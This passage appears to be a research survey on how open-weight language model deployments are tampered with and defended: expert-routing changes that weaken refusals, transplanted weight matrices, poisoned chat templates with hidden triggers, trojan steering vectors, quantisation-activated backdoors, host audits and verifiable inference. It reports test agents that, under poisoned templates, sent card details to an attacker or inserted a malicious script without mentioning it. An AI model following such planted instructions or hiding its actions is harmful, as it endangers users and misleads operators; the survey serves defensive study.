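Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would probably keep the setting. The risk varies a lot, though. Moonlight and Qwen3-30B became safer under the same jailbreak, and Qwen1.5-MoE did not give harmful answers to plain requests more often than before. Human graders put the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE at 13.6 points and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite at only 2.5, which chance could explain.

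How a model weights its experts seems to matter. Every model that uses raw scores became significantly less safe at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B did, and only with 2 of its 8 experts, when its accuracy had collapsed. Potraghloo and colleagues also tested the effects of lower total weight and fewer experts separately. Lowering the total weight without removing any expert increased harmful answers in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, the increase probably came from a weaker contribution from the experts as a group.

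Most of the damage happens early in the answer, as the account of shallow safety training would predict. Of the 101 answers from Qwen1.5-MoE that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. The repair in the last column therefore runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and keeps at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at small batch sizes. It works less well when a jailbreak sets the answer's opening words. On Ling-lite, such a jailbreak raised harmful answers by 12.5 points with the repair and 6.8 without it.

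### Does refusal sit in particular experts?

If a few experts produce most refusals, an operator could route around them and keep the rest of the model working. But if the experts that handle a topic also produce the refusals on it, routing around them also loses the knowledge of that topic stored in them.

The evidence that particular experts matter comes from intervention studies. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), among others, found that disabling selected units makes mixture-of-experts models much more likely to help with harmful requests.

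Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the other view in *RASET*, using three tests of what changes a router's choices. They measured how many of the eight most used experts two runs share, averaged over layers. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs' routing weights, which is zero when the weights are identical.

One test gave a model the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the routing over the two answers. The control compared refusals of two different harmful requests. Another test used ordinary coding and translation tasks with an added instruction to refuse. The last test paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites on a similar topic.

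| Comparison | Divergence | Shared experts, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and compliance, same request: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.043 | 7.92 |
| Refusals of different requests: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.247 | 5.34 |
| Refusal and compliance, same request: Qwen3-30B | 0.014 | 7.18 |
| Refusals of different requests: Qwen3-30B | 0.349 | 6.71 |
| Refusal and compliance, same request: DeepSeek-V2 | 0.005 | 7.84 |
| Refusals of different requests: DeepSeek-V2 | 0.031 | 5.79 |
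| Coding tasks, with and without the refusal instruction | 0.010 | 7.04 |
| Translation tasks, with and without the refusal instruction | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation, both with the refusal instruction | 0.338 | 2.93 |
| Harmful request and harmless rewrite | 0.101 | Not given |
| Two unrelated harmful requests | 0.236 | Not given |

Routing changed much more with the topic than with the decision to refuse. The rewrites are the weakest evidence because there are only seven pairs, and some also change the topic. For example, one pairs deceiving a boss with getting a good job. These topic changes probably exaggerate the effect of harmful intent, so a test that kept the topic fixed might support Zhang and colleagues even more.

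A bigger problem is that these are averages over many tokens and layers, so a brief difference at the first token of an answer would hardly affect them. Most of the answers that changed in the SafeStart experiments changed at that token.

Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks on five models. An earlier method that forces the router's choices produced harmful text for 47.1% of requests, but only 12.9% of requests got a harmful answer that was also coherent, on topic and specific. Forced routing also cut MMLU accuracy from 69.9% to 59.0%. Their own method, which fine-tunes less than 1% of the parameters and leaves the router unchanged, produced such answers for 50.5% of requests and left MMLU accuracy at 62.4%. Forced routing therefore looks like a poor substitute for fine-tuning if an operator wants useful harmful answers.

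Despite the fine-tuning result, some experts clearly matter more for refusals than others, even if routing isn't itself a mechanism for refusal. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training the selected experts gave a 61.5% success rate by the stricter standard, while training the same number of random experts gave 8.2%.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, fall between these two positions. In three models, they subtracted a refusal direction from the output of a whole layer, which gave attack success rates of 66% to 94%. A direction computed from one expert's output recovered 78% of that effect on average when they chose the best location for it, but only 54% at the location that worked best for the whole layer. They attribute the gap to refusal signals that bypass the experts through attention and earlier layers. Experts selected using routing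 statistics worked better than random ones in GPT-OSS-20B but not in the other two models. Shi and colleagues' test on a 320-billion-parameter model is also consistent with these findings, since most refusals survived until they removed the refusal direction from the attention, dense and expert parts together.

It is also disputed whether experts specialize by topic at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that each of three models uses a "Standing Committee" of experts across all subjects. This is compatible with the RASET figures, in which refusals of unrelated requests share five to seven of the top eight experts. If the same experts handle most subjects, blocking them would damage nearly everything the model does.

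### Safety training that survives a change of route

The effect of safety training can depend on the router. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, can teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that used to comply mostly unrepaired.

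Their method, RASA, trains the two parts separately. It starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plain version that the model refuses and one jailbreak that works. It then alternates between two steps:

- With the router frozen, it trains only the experts that the jailbreaks activate more often than the plain requests do, and teaches them to refuse.
- With the experts frozen, it trains the router so that jailbreaks follow the same routes as the plain requests.

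The router's training objective averages a measure of mismatch over the model's L layers:

Loss = (1/L) Σ_l KL(p_plain,l ‖ p_jailbreak,l)

Each p is the average distribution of routing weights at layer l. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two distributions are equal.

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded the routes that the original OLMoE took on jailbreak prompts. They then forced the safety-trained versions to use those routes while reading the same prompts. These are the shares of safe answers:

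| Jailbreak | Ordinary fine-tuning | Same, old routes | RASA | Same, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

This directly tests pipeline tampering, although the researchers designed it to diagnose training. The weights stay the same, and only the routing changes. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model under its own routing would have called it almost perfectly safe.

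The result also weakens the inference from RASET's small divergences. Ordinary fine-tuning had shifted the average routing on jailbreaks by a KL divergence of only 0.02 to 0.05, yet undoing that shift reduced safety by 38 to 46 percentage points. The two papers use different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a small average change in routing can have a large effect.

RASA works very well against the jailbreaks it trains on. After training on all three kinds, OLMoE gave safe answers to 98–100% of test prompts, up from 10–47%, and Qwen3-30B gave safe answers to 100%, up from 4–9%. According to the paper, the gains carry over to jailbreaks outside the training data, but the evidence for Qwen3-30B is thin. After training on Persuasion alone, it gave safe answers to 0% of FlipAttack prompts and 6% of DeepInception prompts. After training on all three kinds, Qwen3-30B also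 refused 24% of harmless requests, up from 5%.

Liang and colleagues built an attack that searches for prompts whose routes avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary fine-tuning and 12% of the time against RASA. But RASA is designed for an attacker who controls only the prompt. An operator can force routes that no prompt would produce, and isn't limited to the old routes in the table.

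An operator can also restore the original weights of the repaired experts. When the researchers did this, changing 10–15% of the experts in each layer, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left 92% of answers safe.

### The matrices inside a layer

Putting old experts back means swapping weight matrices. Conventional models also have matrices that can be swapped, in the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer.

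In the attention block, three projection matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to compute a weight for each value. A fourth matrix, the output projection, turns the weighted sum of the values into an update to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block works on one token at a time and usually has three matrices:

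m(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

W_up computes a long list of features, W_gate computes a multiplier for each one, and W_down converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the features are (3, 2) and the multipliers are (1, 0), the product is (3, 0), so the gate has switched off the second feature. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are typically feed-forward blocks of this kind.

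In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already traced safety training mainly to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, and especially to their gate matrices.

### Building hybrids to locate refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested this by copying chosen matrices from a safety-trained model into a partner, which they call the base model, that had the same architecture but different safety training. They paired RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and saferlhf_ultra_sft with Llama-3.1-8B, and counted refusals by hand.

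They kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. A hybrid's refusal rate on these requests therefore shows how much of the difference between the two models it has recovered, from none at 0% to all at 100%.

| Base model and test set | Attention matrices transplanted | Feed-forward matrices transplanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
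| DeepSeek, SGXSTest | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| DeepSeek, AdvBench | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek, larger set | 8 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The feed-forward matrices accounted for far more of the refusals than the attention matrices in every test. This may be partly because they hold about four times as many parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. They also accounted for more unwanted refusals. Of 100 harmless requests selected in a similar way, the DeepSeek hybrid with transplanted feed-forward matrices refused 33, and the one with transplanted attention matrices refused 2.

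The evidence on depth is weaker. In the larger test, transplanting the first half of the layers produced 24 refusals, and transplanting the second half produced 44. The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern on two of the three smaller test sets, with 18 and 10 refusals from the first half and none from the second.

Zong and colleagues also divided the feed-forward matrices into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The same middle block came first in all six searches, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. That seems too strong, because refusal depends heavily on combinations of blocks. In the Llama search on SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals, so the first block was chosen by a tie-break. In the larger test, the middle block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, while six blocks produced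 64 and all seven produced 61.

### A loader that mixes approved files

The study was about locating refusal, but its results also suggest an attack. A model's loader is the code that reads the weight files and puts each matrix in its place. Suppose a company checks the hash of each file against a list of everything the developer has published, including the safety-trained model and its base version. A malicious loader could take some matrices from each model. Every file would pass the check, even though nobody had released or tested the combination.

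The hybrid with transplanted attention matrices gives a rough idea of the result. It matches a safety-trained model with the base model's feed-forward matrices, except in smaller parts such as the embeddings and normalisation values. It refused only 8 of the 100 requests. A cruder loader that swapped whole files, which often contain consecutive layers, might produce a model that refuses more often, as the hybrids with half of their layers transplanted did.

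Zong and colleagues did not build such a loader, and they measured only refusals. A hybrid that doesn't refuse might still give useless answers, because neither developer trained its parts to work together. The paired models are also closely related, so matrices from models that had diverged further might not combine as well.

To prevent the attack, the developer can sign a list that ties each matrix to one release, and trusted code can compare the assembled model with that list after loading. Checking each file separately misses the attack because safety depends on the combination of matrices. The loader also needs checking, since an attacker who controls it could add a hook just as easily.

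### When the base model is already public

Swapping matrices is arguably unnecessary for a deliberate operator if the developer also publishes the base model. The operator can download that model, which never learned to refuse, and run it unmodified.

Luo and colleagues found that even base models gave a refusal or an otherwise ethical answer to some of 128 harmful prompts: 21% for Mistral-7B and 37% for Llama-2-7B. Base models are also worse than chat models at following instructions, so a hybrid could in principle combine a chat model's helpfulness with a base model's willingness to answer harmful prompts. But instruction training changes the feed-forward matrices too, and this swap discards those changes. Abliteration keeps them and needs only one model, so swapping matrices adds very little for this operator.

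The objection is weaker when the attacker is a supplier or an insider at a host, because the victim expects the safety-trained model. Replacing it with the whole base model would pass the same file-by-file check, but users would soon notice, because a raw base model often continues a question instead of answering it. A hybrid might be harder to spot, though this advantage depends on the pair of models. The study's "base", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a finished reasoning model that can hold a conversation, so an attacker could substitute it whole instead of building a hybrid.

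If the developer publishes only the safety-trained model, the attacker needs matrices from another source, such as an abliterated copy. Those matrices would fail a check that accepts only the developer's own releases. Withholding the base model therefore helps a little against a malicious loader, but it does not stop operators from abliterating their own copies.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a safeguard that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Removing them cut Qwen3.5's score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 83.2% to 32.4%, and lowered its MMLU score by about five points. Rerouting tokens can't bring back an expert that isn't in the model files. But if the developer has also published the original model, anyone can get the knowledge from that version.

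## Poisoned chat templates and steering vectors in the supply chain

The operator of an open-weight model can also be the victim of pipeline tampering. Most operators get their files from a supplier, and anything the supplier has changed in a template or an add-on runs on the operator's machine with the operator's permissions.

### Who makes the files that people run

Developers typically release weights at full precision, and other people quantise them and publish versions that run on ordinary computers. The usual format is GGUF, which stores the weights and the chat template in a single file.

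In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Ariel Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for roughly 90% of the quantised models on the platform. These files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a small team could realistically read them all, although nobody could run safety tests on every file.

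### A template with a condition in it

The attacker in this study downloads a legitimate GGUF file, replaces its chat template and uploads the result under their own account, without changing the weights or accessing the victim's computer.

The altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the model's input, ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds. The attacker chooses a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as a common way of asking for a careful answer.

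Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with both the altered template and the trigger. With only one of the two, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that baseline on average. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest.

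Larger models mostly followed the hidden instruction more consistently. With the trigger present, accuracy was 19% for Llama 3.2 1B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3-4B, the main exception, still answered 68% of questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are easier to exploit, but they don't claim to have shown that this is the cause. Another possible reason is that a model has to know the right answer to avoid it every time.

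In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded, and never without the trigger. The results also held across four inference engines, the programs that load and run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. For the three models tested on all four, success rates differed from the llama.cpp results by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine has to run the template before passing any input to the model.

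### Agents that follow the hidden instruction

Checking a model's answers limits the damage from wrong ones, but an agent can do harm through tools such as a browser or a command line before anyone checks. Fogel and colleagues ran altered templates on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and reported a total of 3,868 episodes.

On AgentDojo, the triggered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task in 69% of episodes, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without an active backdoor, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either thought only about the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it is safer. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83% of episodes for Mistral-8B and 34% for GPT-OSS-20B. The GPT-OSS-20B figure overstates the attack's effect,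 since the model chose the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with a clean template.

The benchmarks come with defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails or web pages. Three of the four made little or no difference. The fourth cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task. The test shows that operators can't rely on these defences against poisoned templates, which they weren't designed to catch, but it doesn't show how well they work against prompt injection.

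Two demonstrations used popular open-source agents. In the first, which used a fake shop and fake customer details, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase as requested. In the second, a coding agent added a malicious script to a web application in five triggered runs and didn't mention it in its explanation. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, so it could harm people who had never used the model.

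### Scans that look for something else

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, where automatic scanners check uploads for malware and unsafe code. The scanners raised no warnings, and the researchers then removed the files. A poisoned template is ordinary text that uses standard features of the template language and contains no malware in the usual sense. It harms people only through what the model does with the prompt it produces. Running the template in a sandbox therefore doesn't help, because a sandbox stops it from executing dangerous code on the computer but doesn't change that prompt.

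The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. Within a week, the company decided that it was not a vulnerability in its platform, but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download, though users can hardly do this if they don't know that the file contains a program.

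### Templates that carry safety rules

The template's position ahead of the user's text can also be useful for safety. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that label the user's message as untrusted and remove any role markers the user typed into it. They tested one model per family on 100 jailbreak prompts. Combining such a template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised the refusal rate by an average of 12.5% over the unprotected models. The models still answered all 100 ordinary factual questions, although such questions are an easy test for excessive refusal.

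These templates protect an operator from hostile users but not from a hostile supplier. They also make poisoned templates a little harder to find, because a comparison with the developer's original template will flag helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

### A steering vector with two jobs

Suppliers also share files containing steering vectors, which a hook adds to a model's residual stream, for instance to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source libraries that load these files. None checked a signature or hash, and all of them let the file's contents change any layer. Four could execute code from the file while loading it.

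The researchers then built an add-on that works as advertised but also promotes a brand. It contains one vector that strengthens refusals and another that makes the model mention and praise a chosen company. A small controller reads the residual stream at each step and selects which of the two vectors to add, without changing the model's weights.

They tested it on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six well-known brands of soft drinks, sportswear and cars. These are the averages over the six brands:

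| Model | Brand mentioned, no add-on | Brand mentioned, with add-on | Harmful requests refused, no add-on | Harmful requests refused, with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

Yan and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 97.8%, counting any answer to a neutral shopping question that mentions the brand. Models often mention famous brands anyway, so the average increase, from 33% to 82%, better measures the attack's effect. The refusal figures may matter more in practice, because an operator who tested the add-on for its advertised purpose would find that it worked very well, especially on Mistral 7B.

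A steering vector is only a list of numbers and can't determine when it is applied, so this trojan also needs the controller, which the library installs while loading the file. A library that accepted only numbers would probably block this version of the attack, but not a vector that does harm all the time. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoned example data produced vectors that weaken refusals. They also propose a defence that filters suspicious changes to the residual stream while the model runs, which cut the attack's success by 80% in the configuration they tested.

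### Weights that misbehave after quantisation

A supplier can also plant behaviour in the weights that stays hidden until the model is quantised. The supplier trains the model both to behave normally with the released weights and to misbehave after the kind of slight changes that quantisation makes to every weight. This attack changes θ through training, so it isn't pipeline tampering in the strict sense. But quantisation, which activates it, is a routine part of deployment, usually performed by someone with no bad intentions.

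In *ALL-IN-ONE*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models so that any of 13 such steps would activate a planted behaviour. The steps included several kinds of quantisation and pruning, as well as merging, which combines the weights of two models. They planted each of three behaviours separately in four models: answering harmful requests, mentioning a fast-food brand, and switching to Chinese after a trigger phrase. The planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations of model, behaviour and step.

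As released, the altered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6% of harmful requests, about the same as the untouched model's 7%. After one common type of 4-bit quantisation, it complied with 76%. Converting it to a 4-bit GGUF file instead raised compliance only to 11%, but after the same conversion, the version with planted advertising mentioned the brand in 92% of answers. The grader counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the compliance figures may include some useless answers.

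In this attack, an honest repackager might test the full-precision model, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the harmful version by converting it. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the form people will run. Benchmark scores give only a weak warning, since the altered models averaged between 91% and 101% of the original models' scores, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

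### What each check would catch

| Problem | Hash of the weights | Publisher's signature | Template review | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repackager poisons the template | Misses it | Identifies the repackager | Catches it unless well disguised | Catch it if a test includes the trigger |
| A supplier poisons a steering file | Misses it | Identifies the supplier | Misses it | Catch it if they cover the affected topic |
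| Weights misbehave after quantisation | Misses it | Identifies the supplier | Misses it | Catch it on the quantised copy, unless it also needs a trigger |
| Someone alters the released weights | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | May catch it |

Behavioural tests cannot detect a poisoned template unless they include the trigger, because without it the template gives the model exactly the same input as the original. The Chinese-language backdoor combines this problem with quantisation. After the 4-bit quantisation described above, Llama 3.1 8B switched languages for 95% of prompts with the trigger phrase and none of those without it, so even an operator who tested the quantised copy would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

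A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. GGUF files currently circulate without signatures. A signed build record would be more useful because it states which source files went into a download and what the publisher did to them. Conventional software already has a standard for such records, called SLSA. A build record could show that a GGUF file came from the developer's release through conversion alone, with the template unchanged. Even an accurate record would not reveal something harmful that the original developer had planted in the weights.

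Reviewing the template is the easiest check and probably the most neglected. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two files and shows the differences. They also describe a scanner that looks for templates that test the user's words and then insert an instruction. The scanner would have caught their own files, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise this pattern. Since there are only a few thousand distinct templates, a platform might do better to keep a list of human-reviewed templates and flag everything else.

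An operator also needs to know that the rest of the pipeline is as intended. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) argues that, for hosted models, a register of approved configurations has to cover the tokenizer version, the decoding rule and the version of the software that runs the model, as well as the weights.

### What hosts have been serving

A host's customers can't inspect the model's files. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosts also have a financial reason to secretly substitute smaller or more heavily quantised models, which cost less to run.

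Audits have found many differences between hosts, though most have innocent explanations. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the audited Llama services deviated from the reference weights. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy of the model in November 2025. Groq and Silicon Flow matched what they advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which can change a model's answers without any change to the weights and probably explains much of their divergence.

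*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, classified 36 services offering more recent models, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. Ten used 4-bit weights, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting. Changes to T and D are thus fairly common among hosts, some of which disclose them.

The audit method in *API-TAIL* needs only the returned text and a local copy of the claimed model. It measures how improbable each answer is under that model, adjusts for the overall temperature of the batch, and counts the answers that still look improbable. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. In simulations where a host replaced 10% of answers with those of another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, it never detected substitution at that rate in one setting where the substitute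 was the previous Qwen release, served by the developer itself.

The audit treats added system prompts and different decoding settings as legitimate, since honest hosts use them. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 7% for each of the 26 ordinary services, but it also means that an audit designed to find substituted models may overlook pipeline tampering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Its audit can detect 4-bit copies but does no better than chance at telling neighbouring temperatures apart.

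A dishonest host can also try to recognise audit requests and send those to the genuine model. An audit is therefore more convincing if its requests look like ordinary traffic.

### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Verifiable inference tries to replace statistical suspicion with evidence about a particular answer. One proposal, from Karvonen and colleagues, uses the fact that the random numbers in a sampler come from a seed. Many programs pick each token by adding random noise g_i to its logit z_i, scaled by the temperature τ, and taking the largest result:

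score_i = z_i + τ g_i

If the host and the customer agree on the seed, the customer can rerun the model on the same text and calculate which token should have won at every step. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly. The rest differ because computers round numbers differently, so the method measures by how much the host's token lost:

gap = score(customer's token) − score(host's token)

Suppose the customer's calculation gives the top token a score of 5.2. If the host returned a token that scored 5.1, rounding could easily explain the difference, but if it scored only 2.2, something else has probably changed. A single large gap is weak evidence, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens.

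The host's only extra work is using the agreed seed. The customer has to run the model once over each checked answer, which takes less time than generating it because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was detectable within a few thousand tokens on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but the standard score couldn't reliably detect it on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the comparison group of honest runs included different kinds of hardware.

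The method assumes the customer has the weights and knows the exact template, settings and sampling procedure the host promised to use. Customers don't need a seed at temperature zero, so they can already check hosts of open-weight models this way. But a dishonest host could use the promised configuration only for requests at temperature zero.

Replay should also expose a poisoned template, because the customer uses the clean one and will get different answers to triggered requests. This works only if the customer replays at least one triggered request. If one request in 1,000 contains the trigger and the customer replays 100 at random, the chance of that is about 10%.

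### Checking a few paths through the network

Replay requires a computer that can run the whole model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check for customers who don't have one. The host records every internal value it computed and sends a short cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing the record later. The customer then follows a random path backwards through the network:

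1. Pick one value in the output and ask for it, along with all the values that feed into it.
2. Use the true weights to check that those inputs produce that value.
3. Pick one of the inputs at random and repeat, until the path reaches the original request.

Checking isolated values can miss a wrong model, because it often differs noticeably only in its later layers. Checking a complete path links the answer to the customer's request, which the host can't alter.

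Producing this evidence takes milliseconds. In one earlier system, a full cryptographic proof covering every step of the calculation takes around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that models with substantially different behaviour also have substantially different internal values, and that random paths will reveal this. Experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier supported the assumption, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed. But Anchuri and colleagues claim only that their method can detect the use of a substantially different model. If a hook changes only a few values on certain requests, a check of a few random paths might miss it. The check also reveals some of the model's internals, which matters little when the weights are already public.

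Other designs make different compromises. *TensorCommitments* adds only 0.97% to the host's computing time for LLaMA2 and needs no GPU on the customer's side, but it needs a trusted party to set it up. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the host rerun randomly chosen parts of the calculation inside a protected area of its processor, so customers have to trust the chip's maker.

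*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents the design that covers most of the pipeline. The host commits in advance to its weights, template, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and can then prove that an answer came from that configuration without revealing it, which makes the design suitable for closed models. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the default settings, a host could also skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Because the prompts stay hidden, a proof can show that the host used the same prompt as before but not that the prompt is harmless. If the template was already poisoned when the host committed to it, every later proof would still be valid.

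### Operators who tamper on purpose

All of these checks help someone who wants an unmodified model and would reject a bad file or leave a bad host. An operator who tampers deliberately already knows the pipeline has changed. They can remove a check that blocks unsigned templates, or use another program. Safety rules in a template are just as easy to delete. A valid signature may even help this operator by confirming that the copy is genuine before they change how it runs.

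Verifiable inference doesn't help the operator's victims either. It only works if a customer knows which configuration the host promised and can demand evidence. Someone who receives a fraudulent email written by a tampered model has no agreement with the operator, no record of the request and no seed. The operator has no reason to provide a proof, and the recipient can't tell from the email that one should exist.

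## Fine-tuning-resistant safeguards tested without fine-tuning

An operator who tampers on purpose can delete any check outside the weights, so some researchers try to build safeguards into the weights themselves. Most of them design these safeguards to resist fine-tuning, which leaves open how well the safeguards work against an operator who never trains the model.

### Practising against simulated attacks

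Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats a loop:

1. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
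3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave a safer copy, while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary text about the same.

As a training objective, this means choosing weights θ that minimise

λ_1 · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ_2 · L_ordinary(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E averages over several kinds of attack, and λ_1 and λ_2 set the balance between the two goals. L_ordinary combines the model's error on ordinary text with the distance its residual stream has moved since the loop began. TAR approximates step 3 by applying to the original weights the correction that would have improved the attacked copy, because an exact calculation would require tracing every weight's effect through the whole attack.

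The choice of L_safety makes a big difference. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers tried making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the error shot up in the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell. A loss that makes the attacked copy uncertain about every next token worked better, eventually keeping the error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used DPO, which trains the attacked copy to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer.

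Averaged across 26 fine-tuning attacks, Llama 3 8B with TAR scored 35.2% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and with an earlier safeguard called RMU, accuracy rose back to 64.9% after the attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. The version for refusals was much weaker. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama.

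### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker train but makes the training ruin the model. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful examples and g_benign the gradient for ordinary ones. A step of size η against g_harm changes the error on ordinary text by about

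−η (g_harm · g_benign)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the error on ordinary text goes up. For example, with g_harm = (1, 0), g_benign = (−0.8, 0.6) and a step of 0.1, it rises by about 0.08. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients:

Loss = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains ordinary refusals and keeps the model usable, since general ability fell almost to chance when the researchers left it out. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

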